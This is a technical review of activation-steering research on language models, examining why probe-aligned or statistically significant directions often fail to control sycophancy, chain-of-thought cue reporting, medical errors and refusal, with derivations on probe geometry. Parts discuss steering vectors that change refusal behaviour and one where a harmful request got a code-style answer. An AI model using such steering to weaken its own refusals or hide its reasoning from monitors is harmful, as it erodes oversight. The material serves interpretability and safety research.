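### Converting the cosines to Z-scores

We cannot decide between the two findings by testing against random directions, because converting cosines to isotropic Z-scores within one model multiplies them all by √d, which leaves a correlation unchanged. With Z-scores in place of cosines, Li's correlation in Qwen2.5-7B would still be −0.92 and Ong's would still be near zero.

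At these widths, even moderate cosines have large Z-scores, as with the persona vectors of Zhong and Li. A cosine of −0.1 in Qwen2.5-7B has a Z-score of −6.0. Li's regression for template A predicts that a vector with that cosine would raise compliance by 12.5 percentage points more per unit of the multiplier than a perpendicular vector, but Ong's data provide no basis for expecting it to reduce refusal.

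In Li's results, similar Z-scores also correspond to very different predicted effects. The same cosine has a Z-score of −6.4 in Llama 2 7B and −7.2 in Qwen 32B, but the predicted rise in compliance under template A is 3.7 points in Llama and 19.3 in Qwen.

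## Highly significant geometry without the intended control

In Li and colleagues' experiments, vectors that opposed the refusal direction tended to reduce refusal. Three other studies from 2026, however, found geometric relations far outside the random range in models where steering did not give the researchers the control they wanted. Each used a different null, and none of these tests against a null measured the effect of steering.

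### Agreeing with opinions and agreeing with facts

A vector that reduces sycophancy should make a model less willing to agree with whatever the user believes, but should not stop it from agreeing when the user is right. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by presenting both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user thinks that cats are better pets than dogs in one conversation, and that dogs are better in another. The prompt tells the model to act as a friend in a casual chat and answer yes or no. If the model agrees in both conversations, it has no stable preference.

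On seven topics, mostly matters of taste, the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, which Buchan counts as sycophantic. On six topics with a clear scientific answer, it almost never agreed with the false statement and usually agreed with the true one.

The steering vector was the mean activation when the model disagreed minus the mean when it agreed, at layer 8 of 32. The table shows how often the model agreed with the user.

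| Statements | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic topics, both sides | 93% | 33% | 9% |
| True statements on scientific topics | 89% | 78% | 72% |

The vector did reduce sycophancy, but it also made the model less willing to affirm that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism. (The 89% is the average of Buchan's rates for the six topics. Buchan's own comparison starts from 95.7%, which matches the average without the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, where agreement began at 55%.)

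The side effect was larger under a neutral prompt with no mention of friendship. Before steering, the model agreed sycophantically on only 5% of trials under this prompt, but steering at α = 1 still cut its agreement with three true statements from 100% to 70%, compared with 97% under the casual prompt. Each of these figures comes from about 30 answers.

### What the random splits reject

Buchan then asked whether the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. The data were 149 activations from sycophantic agreement and 54 from agreement with true statements. Buchan computed the first ten principal components of each group and compared the two ten-dimensional subspaces by their Grassmann similarity:

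similarity = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θ_k) / k

Here k is 10 and the θs are the principal angles. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, θ₂ is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The similarity is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. With k = 1, it is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions.

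The similarity was 0.153. To build the null distribution, Buchan pooled all 203 activations and divided them at random into groups of 149 and 54, repeating this 500 times. The random groups had an average similarity of 0.317 with a standard deviation of 0.021. The reported Z-score is −7.86 (a figure caption gives −7.5).

The test rejects the hypothesis that the labels "sycophantic" and "factual" are interchangeable, under which dividing the activations by kind of agreement would give subspaces no more different than dividing them at random. The Z-score of −7.86 is negative because the two subspaces are less alike than those of random groups. The calculation does not use the steering vector, so replacing it with any other vector would not change the Z-score.

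An isotropic null would reverse the sign of the result. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an average similarity of k/d = 10/4,096, or about 0.0024. The observed 0.153 is about 60 times as large, so under this null the same measurement would be strong evidence that the two kinds of agreement are unusually similar.

Comparison with random splits also doesn't establish whether the groups differ because of the kind of agreement or because of the subject. The real split separates both, with pets and coffee in one group and vaccines and the moon landing in the other. A random split scatters the repeated trials on each topic across both groups, so its groups share their subject matter. Any division by topic might therefore give a similarity below 0.317. A fairer null would assign whole topics to groups, using the 1,716 ways to choose seven of the 13 topics.

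Buchan also measured how much of the steering vector lay in each subspace. With ten components, 31% of the vector's squared length lay in the sycophantic subspace and 33% in the factual one. The ratio of the first share to the second was between 0.90 and 0.97 for all three subspace sizes tested. So the two kinds of agreement can be distinguished in the model's activations, but the steering vector lies about equally in both subspaces.

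Steering reduced sycophantic agreement much more, even though the push at layer 8 is the same for every activation. Buchan suggests that the push's effect develops differently as the model writes its answer. The model may also have been further from reversing its answers about facts. The similar agreement rates of 93% and 96% don't rule this out, because a rate close to 100% gives little information about how large a push would reverse the answer. Buchan acknowledges that agreeing with both sides may be a sign of shallow agreement.

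A behavioural measure predicted the effect of steering much better than the geometry did. For each topic, Buchan took the lower of the model's two agreement rates. This rate correlated at 0.88 with the size of the steering effect, and at 0.84 on 12 new topics. Part of the relation may be mechanical, because the model has less agreement to lose on a topic where it already rejects one side.

### Aligned vectors that do not steer

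In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried to get models to report more of what influences their answers. They used multiple-choice questions with an added cue pointing to a wrong option, such as an appeal to a Stanford professor's opinion. Another model judged whether the written reasoning mentioned the cue. The main steering vectors were the mean activation on responses that mentioned the cue minus the mean on responses that did not.

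The researchers built one vector from each of three question sets (BBH, GPQA and MMLU) and a fourth from all three together, then computed the cosines between them. Cosines between random directions in these models have a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020. The table gives the results for the professor cue.

| Model | Cosines between the vectors | Change in responses that mention the cue |
|---|---|---|
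| Gemma-3 4B | 0.92 for MMLU and pooled, otherwise 0.00 to 0.20 | Near zero on all three sets |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.30 to 0.64 | Near zero on BBH and MMLU, +5 points on GPQA |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.72 to 0.91 among GPQA, MMLU and pooled; 0.04 to 0.17 with BBH | +26 points on MMLU, +10 on BBH, +6 on GPQA |

All six of Qwen's cosines are at least 15 standard deviations above the random average, yet steering had almost no effect. The 5-point rise on GPQA is within the noise for 136 questions, and across all four kinds of cue on GPQA, the rate rose only from 47% to 48%.

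These cosines compare steering vectors with one another, not with the normal of a probe's boundary. They are grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that vectors built from different question sets are unrelated. Responses that mention a cue evidently differ from those that don't in a similar way across question sets. But this difference can be reproducible without causing the model to mention the cue.

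A stricter cosine threshold is unlikely to identify the vectors that work, even though Qwen's cosines are lower than the high ones in Gemma-3 12B. In the same study, Nguyen and colleagues built vectors for the four cues from templated text and compared them at one middle layer. The average cosine was 0.88 in both Gemma models, but only the larger one responded reliably to steering. Conversely, the BBH vector in Gemma-3 12B hardly aligned with the other vectors but worked on its own question set and on MMLU.

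In Gemma-3 4B, the vector for a hint about how to hack the grader and the vector for an unethical insider tip had a cosine of −0.84, a Z-score of about −42. Both vectors should make the model mention its cue more often, so their pointing in nearly opposite directions is strange. On their own cues, they changed the rate of mentions by +2 and −1 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The vectors come from layers 33 and 15, and Nguyen and colleagues do not interpret the cosine.

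Even the success in Gemma-3 12B may not depend much on direction. Four ways of building the vector raised the rate on MMLU by 24 to 28 points. Two of them used optimisation, and on GPQA, where the researchers compared directions, the optimised vectors were almost perpendicular to the averaged ones. Tripling the steering strength made no difference either. The paper lists no experiments that steer with random vectors, so some of the gain could come from disturbing the model in any direction, like the average effect of random directions in *SteerCheck*.

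### Shuffled labels and medical errors

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied whether signs of an error in a model's activations can help to correct the error. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times. Liu sorted the wrong answers into factual errors, breaks in reasoning and "overthinking". A wrong answer counted as overthinking if it was long and the model got the question right at least 60% of the time, whatever caused the error. A linear probe distinguished overthinking from the other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class.

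For each kind of error, Liu subtracted the mean activation on those wrong answers from the mean on correct answers and scaled the result to unit length. The average of the three vectors is the shared direction, which points from wrong answers in general towards correct ones. The specificity ratio is the share of a vector's squared length that is perpendicular to the shared direction:

specificity = ‖v − proj(v)‖² / ‖v‖²

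where proj(v) is the part of v along the shared direction. The reported value is 0.119, so 88% of the squared length is common to all three kinds of error.

To test whether this overlap was unusual, Liu shuffled the error labels among 6,000 wrong answers 10,000 times. Like the sign-randomized null, this keeps the data and randomizes only the labels. The shuffled ratios had a mean of 0.370 and a standard deviation of 0.155, and all of them were above the observed 0.119, which gives p < 0.0001. But the Z-score is only −1.6, which would give a p-value of about 0.05 under a normal distribution. The two p-values can differ this much because the null distribution is far from normal and has a short lower tail.

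Taken at face value, the test rejects the hypothesis that the error labels are interchangeable, in favour of an unusually large overlap with the shared direction. But the null specificity of 0.370 is puzzlingly high. After shuffling, the three groups are random samples of the same errors, so with 2,000 answers in each, their means should almost coincide. The three vectors should then be nearly parallel, with a specificity close to zero. The calculation probably differed from its description. Liu has other evidence for the overlap that does not rely on shuffling. The difference between overthinking and factual errors, which involves no correct answers, has a cosine of 0.86 with the direction from wrong to correct.

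Whatever the right p-value is, it concerns how different kinds of error relate to one another and does not predict the effect of adding the shared direction to the activations. On 1,273 test questions, adding it lowered accuracy from 65.1% to 53.0%, even though the direction points towards correct answers. Steering corrected 28% of the wrong answers but made 34% of the right ones wrong, and there were more right answers to begin with.

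Vectors for particular kinds of error did little harm, but none of the 29 settings that Liu tried reliably improved accuracy. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to 2.4. The same method raised the number of refusals on 50 borderline requests from 4 to as many as 9, so the code itself worked.

Removing the three directions from the activations lowered the accuracy of a three-way error classifier by only 0.2 points when Liu estimated the directions from one half of the data and tested on the other half. Liu had first estimated them from the same answers used to evaluate the classifier. In that earlier test, removing them lowered accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect, which at first seemed to confirm that the three directions were essential to the error signal.

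The score of 25.8% was a warning, because guessing would give 33.3%. Removing the differences between group means makes the means identical over the whole sample, so if the groups still differ slightly in one part of it, they must differ in the opposite way in the rest. A classifier trained on one part will therefore tend to be wrong on the other, which probably explains the below-chance score. Random directions do not control for this because they are not fitted to the data.

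A related probe, trained to recognise correct answers, was still useful for deciding which of the model's answers to trust. Keeping only the 60% of test answers that it ranked most reliable raised accuracy by 5.5 points. Ranking answers this way requires only that the activations contain information about errors, not that changing them would prevent errors.

### A good detector can be a poor lever

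A probe for a property can use quantities that the property does not affect. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is the property (0 or 1) plus some noise, and the second coordinate is the same noise alone. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, so the mean difference is (1, 0). The probe w = (1, −1) subtracts the noise and recovers the property exactly. The second coordinate makes the probe more accurate, but changing that coordinate does not add more of the property. If the later layers respond only to the first coordinate, a step along w has 1/√2, or 71%, of the effect of a step of the same length along the mean difference.

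Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this gap in three models with a family of directions that runs from a probe to the mean difference:

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of class means, Σ_W is the within-class covariance and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for noise, as the probe in the example does, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at equal KL divergence on neutral text.

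For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked better along directions closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the mean difference. For sentiment, the two had about the same effect. This mechanism can weaken steering along a probe's weights, but it does not explain the failures in the three studies above, because they also steered with differences of means.

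A mean difference can also reflect something correlated with the behaviour, such as a consequence of it. Liu's probe read the last token of a finished answer, after any mistake had been made. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 62.3% there and 54.4% at the end of the question, before the model had begun to reason. Most of the signal therefore appears while the model is writing, so adding a vector based on finished answers may not change the steps that led to the mistake.

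The model seems to use something along the overthinking direction, however. When Liu removed the direction from the activations during generation, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, removing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while removing each of ten random directions changed accuracy by 0.3 points on average and never lowered it by more than 2.0. Disturbing the direction would do harm if it overlaps with ordinary medical reasoning or if correct reasoning requires it, and Liu considers these two explanations equally possible.

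### Compensation and step size

Later layers can also undo a change. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) uses probes to measure how far along diffusion language models are in producing text, which they do by repeatedly refining a whole passage. After steering at layer 6 towards a different point in this process, a probe at that layer would have registered the full intended shift. The probes' readings then moved back layer by layer until they were nearly indistinguishable from the unsteered ones in the final blocks. They moved back less completely after extreme changes.

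A model can also recover from steering in the text it generates. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), steering pushed models towards an irrelevant subject while they answered a question. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. The four smaller models did this much less often.

The simplest explanation for a null result is that the step was too short. Nguyen and colleagues used steps of length 2.5 to 7.5 in all their models, but the same length can be large in one model and tiny in another. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average variance per dimension within a class is about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B but 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3 12B, which Nguyen and colleagues also used. The standard deviation along an average dimension in Gemma-3 12B is therefore at least 63, and a step of length 5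 is less than a tenth of that. The two studies used different layers and texts, so this comparison is rough. It makes the lack of effect in the smaller Gemma model less surprising, but the large effect in the bigger one more surprising.

Longer steps do not always help. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) looked for directions that represent syntax in small Qwen models and steered along both probe weights and mean differences. Extending the range of strengths from ±2 to ±5 in Qwen3-0.6B still produced no effect. Liu's steps were about 17% of the activation's length and changed between 38% and 56% of the model's answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail, but the changes weren't corrections.

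A long step can also push activations outside the range in which the later layers work normally. At α = 4, fewer than 68% of the answers in Buchan's experiment were still valid. Liu found that steering along the overthinking probe changed accuracy by +1.5 points at α = 1.5, which is within the noise, and by −3.8 points at α = 3. Perhaps no strength in between works, because the same vector moves every activation, including those of answers that were already correct. Even when Liu shifted the overthinking activations by the gap between the class means, only 58% ended up closer to the correct class.

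### Finer interventions

All these failures involve fixed vectors added to the residual stream, and a more precise intervention may still succeed. The residual stream sums the outputs of many components, so a distinction that is clear in a few attention heads can be hard to isolate there. Genadi and colleagues reduced sycophancy by steering selected heads. They found that the heads with the strongest sycophancy signal attended mainly to the later part of the dialogue, where the user objects, while the heads with the weakest signal attended more evenly. They suggest that steering the heads with the strongest signal reduces the weight of the user's objection, so the model relies more on its first answer.

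Buchan points out that this could test the two explanations for the unequal effects on opinions and facts. If the residual stream blurs a distinction that individual heads represent clearly, steering those heads should reduce sycophantic agreement without changing factual agreement. If the difference arises only as the model generates its answer, steering heads at a single layer should fail in the same way as the original vector. Better accuracy after a user objects does not show which explanation is right, because a model can achieve it by resisting all users' objections.

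Better labels might be enough even without finer components. Buchan's vector contrasts all agreement with all disagreement, so its construction doesn't separate sycophantic agreement from factual agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built separate mean-difference vectors for agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones. In Qwen3-30B, the two vectors had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 but 0.07 by layer 25. Steering effects first appeared at around layer 20.

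In Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Buchan's model, steering along the sycophantic vector changed agreement with false claims by 7.1 percentage points on average across layers, and changed other behaviours by at most 0.6 points on average. Buchan's layer 8 may therefore have been too early to separate sycophantic agreement from other behaviours, although Buchan's own vector had almost no effect at layer 24. However, Vennemeyer and colleagues' models hardly ever agreed with false claims before steering, so the main experiments tested adding sycophancy, which is less useful than testing its removal.

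Liu also trained a small non-linear network to adapt the intervention to each activation. The network was trained to move overthinking activations towards the mean for correct answers, with a penalty for changing activations that were already correct. It halved the distance to that mean but raised accuracy by only 2.8 points (p = 0.025), correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct answers wrong.

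## Directions nearly perpendicular to a boundary that still steer

In the failures above, researchers found strong geometric relations but little control. Conversely, a small cosine between a steering vector and a probe's weights doesn't show that the vector has no effect, even when everything is linear. In *SteerCheck*, random directions almost perpendicular to the steering vector still had about a quarter of its effect.

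### A probe and its own class means

Let δ be the difference between the two class means and Σ the covariance of the activations within each class. Linear discriminant analysis chooses the weights w that make the gap between the classes' mean scores, w·δ, as large as possible relative to the spread of scores within a class, √(wᵀΣw). Up to scale, the answer is

w = Σ⁻¹δ

The gap equals the dot product of Σ^(1/2)w and Σ^(−1/2)δ, so it cannot exceed the product of their lengths. The length of Σ^(1/2)w is the spread, so the ratio of gap to spread is at most the length of Σ^(−1/2)δ. The ratio reaches this limit when the two vectors are parallel, which gives w = Σ⁻¹δ.

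Adding δ to an activation changes the probe's score by w·δ = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. This is positive for any non-zero δ, because a covariance matrix with an inverse has only positive eigenvalues. The mean difference therefore always raises the score, but its angle with w can be wide. Take

Σ = diag(100, 1), δ = (10, 1)

so that the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the second a standard deviation of 1. The class means differ by one standard deviation in each. The probe's weights are w = (10/100, 1/1) = (0.1, 1), and

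cos(w, δ) = (0.1 × 10 + 1 × 1) / (√1.01 × √101) = 2/10.1 = 0.198

The angle is 79 degrees, yet adding δ moves the mean of the negative class exactly to the mean of the positive class. The score rises by 2, or 1.4 within-class standard deviations.

A step along w raises the probe's score by the same amount with a fifth of the length. Starting at the negative mean, the activation moves by (0.2, 2.0), which is twice as far as it needs to go to match the positive mean in the second coordinate and hardly any of the way in the first. The probe now gives it a typical positive score, but its distance from the positive mean, with each coordinate measured in its own standard deviations, has only fallen from 1.41 to 1.39.

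The cosine in this example is the lowest possible when one variance is 100 times the other. Let a and b be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ. Every eigenvalue λ satisfies (λ − a)(λ − b) ≤ 0, which implies

‖Σw‖² + ab‖w‖² ≤ (a + b) w·Σw

The left side is at least 2√(ab)‖Σw‖‖w‖, because the sum of two squares is at least twice the product. Since δ = Σw, dividing through gives

cos(w, δ) ≥ 2√(ab) / (a + b)

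| Largest variance divided by smallest | Lowest possible cosine | Angle | Z-score in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0° | 64 |
| 10 | 0.575 | 54.9° | 36.8 |
| 100 | 0.198 | 78.6° | 12.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 86.4° | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 88.9° | 1.3 |

In the last row, a test against random directions might detect no relation between a probe and the mean difference of the classes it separates. Real activations can be even more uneven. At the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, where Quemy found 99% of the variance in one direction, the variance in that direction is about 350,000 times the average of the others. But these are worst cases, and the actual cosine depends on the direction of δ.

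The angle also depends on the units of the coordinates, while the change in score does not. If we divide the first coordinate of every activation by 10, the mean difference becomes (1, 1). To keep the scores the same, we must multiply the probe's first weight by 10, so the probe also becomes (1, 1). The cosine rises from 0.198 to 1, but w·δ is still 2. Sadeghi and Becker face the same issue when they use a linear map to carry directions from one model to another. They transform a steering vector with the map itself, and a probe with the transpose of the map from the second model back to the first.

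They also give an identity that recovers the mean difference from a probe. If a share π of the activations is positive, the covariance of all activations together is Σ_h = Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, and

Σ_h w = (1 + π(1 − π) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) δ

With equal classes, the example gives Σ_h w = (15, 1.5), which is 1.5 times δ. Someone who has only a discriminant probe and some unlabelled activations from the same distribution can therefore find the direction that joins the class means. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, that direction was the one that mattered for behaviour. They assumed that only the component of a push along δ has any effect, and used this to predict where along their family of directions steering should work best. The prediction was right for all six combinations of model and concept.

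### When the two directions coincide

The weights Σ⁻¹δ are parallel to δ exactly when δ is an eigenvector of Σ. This holds for every δ if the activations vary equally in all directions. Otherwise, it holds only if δ lies along a principal axis or in the span of principal axes with equal variance.

Bodin and colleagues prove a related result without mentioning discriminant analysis. They assume that the density of all activations together is elliptical, meaning that it depends only on the Mahalanobis distance from the centre (distance measured in standard deviations along the principal axes). They also assume that a hyperplane perpendicular to one principal axis, u, separates the two classes perfectly. The difference between the class means is then parallel to u, the boundary normal, so it gives the shortest route across the boundary.

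The proof uses symmetry. Reflecting every activation across the centre along any principal axis other than u leaves the density unchanged, because Mahalanobis distance involves only squared coordinates. It also leaves the labels unchanged, because they depend only on the coordinate along u. Within each class, opposite deviations along the reflected axis are therefore equally likely and average to zero. Since this holds for every axis other than u, both class means lie on the line through the centre along u, and their difference is parallel to u.

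Bodin and colleagues' assumption requires the boundary to be almost exactly perpendicular to the axis u, though they call it mild because u may have little variance. If the density is elliptical and the boundary's normal is some other vector n, the mean difference is parallel to Σ_h n. Suppose the overall covariance Σ_h is diag(100, 1) and n is (0.1, 1), which is within six degrees of the second axis. The mean difference then points along (10, 1), within six degrees of the first axis, so a slight tilt of the boundary can turn the mean difference almost completely toward the high-variance axis.

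The weights of a logistic regression sometimes agree very well with the mean difference. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared the two at every layer in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, using directions for compassion and honesty built from 50 scenarios each. For honesty, the model played someone who had made a specific mistake, and two otherwise identical system prompts told it either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect.

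| Model and trait | Mean cosine across layers |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, compassion | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, compassion | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, honesty | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | 0.80 |

The two classes also overlapped more for honesty in Qwen. Herbster and colleagues explain that when classes overlap like this, logistic regression rotates its boundary to classify more examples correctly, which turns its weights away from the mean difference.

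Regularization probably contributes to the high values. Logistic regression usually includes a penalty on large weights, as it did here. With equally large classes, the gradient of its loss at w = 0 is proportional to −δ, so training starts by moving the weights along δ. A strong penalty keeps the weight vector short and close to that initial direction. The effective strength of a given penalty depends on the scale of the activations, which differs greatly between models. A cosine of 0.99 may therefore reflect the penalty as much as the shape of the classes.

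### A feature 81 degrees from the probe

Kazei (2026) reports a much wider angle in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 2,048 dimensions. Many of the questions were about events after the model's training data ended. It answered 235 correctly, refused to answer 147 and got 402 wrong. A linear probe on the final activation before the answer distinguished refusals from wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for always guessing "wrong".

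The angle between the probe's weights and the difference of class means was 63 degrees (cosine 0.46). Almost all of the mean difference lay in the plane of the two strongest principal components, where the wrong answers also varied most. As in the two-dimensional example, the probe gave less weight to those directions.

Kazei then looked for the refusal signal in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of 32,768 directions. One of them, feature 2191, corresponds to the word "as". Nearly all of the model's refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023", and the feature was active before every refusal. Its direction was 81 degrees from the probe's refusal direction (a cosine of 0.16).

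For 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, Kazei added a multiple of the feature's direction once, to the activation after the final block at the last token of the prompt. The model then wrote its answer without further intervention. Adding 200 units made a refusal opening the most likely first token for none of the 30 questions. Adding 400 units did so for 11, and adding 750 units, a little under half the typical length of an activation, did so for all 30.

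Kazei repeated the test on 201 other wrong answers, comparing the feature with the probe's direction and with a vector optimized to make refusal openings likely. The table shows the share of answers whose first token became a refusal opening at each push size, measured in multiples of the typical activation length.

| Direction | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe's refusal direction | 22% | 29% | 35% | 45% | 92% |
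| Feature 2191 | 40% | 64% | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimized vector | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The probe's direction was the weakest of the three. The version used for steering came from a probe fitted only to questions about recent events, and its cosine with the feature was 0.25. The optimized vector had a cosine of 0.64 with the feature but only 0.22 with the probe's direction.

The overlap between the feature and the probe explains little of the feature's effect. A push of 0.46 along the feature gives 100% refusal openings and includes a push of 0.25 × 0.46, or about 0.12, along the probe's direction. A push of that size along the probe's direction alone gives 22%. The overlap could, however, explain most of the probe direction's effect. A push of 0.91 along the probe's direction gives 92% and includes a push of about 0.23 along the feature, which alone would give roughly 70%.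 These calculations are rough because the effects need not add up.

As controls, three random directions and one from a probe trained on shuffled labels were tested at comparable strengths, and they produced refusal openings in at most 40% of cases. Being active before refusals was also not enough to make a feature useful for steering. A feature for apologies was active before 97% of refusals, but pushing along it produced no answers beginning with "Sorry" or "Oops" in 60 attempts.

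These pushes control a behaviour narrower than refusal. After the push of 750 units, a judge counted 30% of the full answers as refusals. A push along the probe's direction also gave 30%, and forcing the first word to be "As", without changing the activations, gave 37%. With 30 questions per condition, these rates are indistinguishable. In one answer, after a push along the probe's direction, the model began "As of 2024" and then named the wrong director for the film *Emilia Pérez*. The intervention also came just before the map from activations to words, so no later layer could undo it.

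An angle of 81 degrees is close to perpendicular, but its cosine of 0.16 has a Z-score of 7.2 in 2,048 dimensions. A test against random directions would have detected the relation, which would be missed only if small cosines were treated as negligible.

### Eight hundred orthogonal vectors for writing code

A 2024 experiment, described in an online forum post, went further and required the vectors to be exactly perpendicular. It started with a vector of length 7 that acted at layer 8 of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, another model with 2,048 dimensions. The vector made the model answer any question in Python code. When asked how to build a bomb, for instance, the model wrote the outline of a software class named "Bomb".

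The author then trained a new vector by gradient descent to produce the same activations at layer 16, removing any component along the original after every training step. Each later vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The procedure produced 1,558 vectors before new ones shrank towards zero. More than 800 of them made the model write code, mostly in Python. With the later vectors, the model mostly refused the harmful question or gave an ordinary answer.

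One reader suggested that there might be a single true "code" direction, and that each vector works because it has a moderate cosine with that direction, say 0.3. Another reader replied with a proof that a space of 2,048 dimensions has room for very few such vectors.

Let k be the supposed code direction, with length 1. Suppose that m unit vectors each have a cosine of at least c with k, and that no two of them have a dot product above ε, where ε is smaller than c². Split each vector into a part along k and a part perpendicular to it:

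θᵢ = aᵢk + √(1 − aᵢ²) uᵢ, with aᵢ ≥ c

where uᵢ is a unit vector perpendicular to k. The parts along k contribute aᵢaⱼ, which is at least c², to the dot product of any two vectors. To bring the total down to ε, the perpendicular parts must point away from each other:

uᵢ·uⱼ ≤ −(c² − ε) / (1 − c²)

Only a few vectors can all point away from one another. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, and it consists of m ones and m(m − 1) dot products, so

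0 ≤ m − m(m − 1)(c² − ε)/(1 − c²)

m ≤ 1 + (1 − c²)/(c² − ε)

For c = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, this allows at most 12 vectors. The reply's limit of 23 comes from counting each pair of vectors once, whereas the squared sum contains each pair twice. That limit is still true, but looser than necessary. Neither limit depends on the dimension of the space.

Vectors that are exactly perpendicular to one another can serve as axes of the space. The squared cosines between k and all the axes add up to 1, so at most 1/c² of the vectors can have a cosine of c or more with k. For c = 0.3, the limit is 11 vectors.

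### What remains of a single code direction

If 800 mutually perpendicular vectors each have a cosine of at least c with one direction, c can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. In 2,048 dimensions, a cosine of 0.035 corresponds to a Z-score of 1.6. So even if a single code direction exists, a test against random directions could not reliably pick out vectors that make the model write code.

A cosine that small could be enough if the vectors are long. The new vectors had lengths of around 20, nearly three times that of the original. A vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035 has a component of 0.7 along the code direction. When the author shortened some of the new vectors to length 7, they stopped working, which fits this explanation. A vector of length 7 needs a cosine of 0.1 to have a component of 0.7, and at most about 100 mutually perpendicular vectors can have a cosine that large with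 the same direction.

But one prediction of this account failed. Averaging several vectors preserves their mean component along the code direction, while their perpendicular parts mostly cancel. If only that component mattered, the average should still produce code, but averaging the first 20 vectors gave a refusal. The average of n perpendicular vectors is shorter than the originals by a factor of √n, and when the author multiplied it by √n, the model wrote code again. The vector's total length therefore seems to matter too, which suggests a non-linear effect.

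Another test, which the post does not report, would be to steer with random vectors of length 20. About one random direction in 18 has a cosine of 0.035 or more with any fixed direction in this space, which gives a vector of that length a component of at least 0.7 along the fixed direction. If a component of 0.7 were enough on its own, about one in 18 of these random vectors should also make the model write code.

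The number 800 may have little to do with code. The author later noted that there also seemed to be about 800 vectors that made the model answer as an alien species, and about 800 that made it pose science problems. The limit on the number of vectors could come from the layers between 8 and 16, or from the vector lengths the optimization happened to reach. Vectors this long may also push the activations into a region that ordinary text never reaches, although they worked on several kinds of prompt.

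### Different vectors with the same effect

Later work treats this as a general problem of interpretation. Kazei cites a 2025 study by Wollschläger and colleagues that found several directions, far from parallel, that control whether a model refuses harmful requests. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour can never determine a unique steering vector. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation. To first order, adding v to the activation changes the scores by Jv. If J maps a vector v₀ to zero, then v and v + v₀ have the same first-order effect, however large the angle between them.

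The algebra is correct, but it requires directions that J maps to zero or nearly zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that such directions make up 94% of the space in Llama-3.1-8B. They based this estimate on how little the activations vary along most directions, not on J, and low variance does not imply low influence. Quemy found that in GPT-2, the directions with the most variance affected predictions less than random directions did.

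They also tested the claim by adding random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and sentiment, and scoring the resulting text with classifiers. The scores for the original and altered vectors differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B, below the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. In a separate test on the same kind of prompts that the steering vectors came from, however, the differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7.

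Venkatesh and Kurapath found that adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the raw output scores 54% to 84% as much as steering itself did in Llama, and 85% to 105% as much in Qwen. They emphasize that replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length moved the scores even more. But the replacement is also a larger change, because it moves the vector √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one does. We should therefore expect the addition to move the scores about 0.71 times as much as the replacement, even if perpendicular directions are nothing special. The observed ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen and lower, 0.47 to 0.68, for Llama.

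A perpendicular vector can leave a classifier's formality score almost unchanged while changing the model's predictions about as much as the steering vector does.
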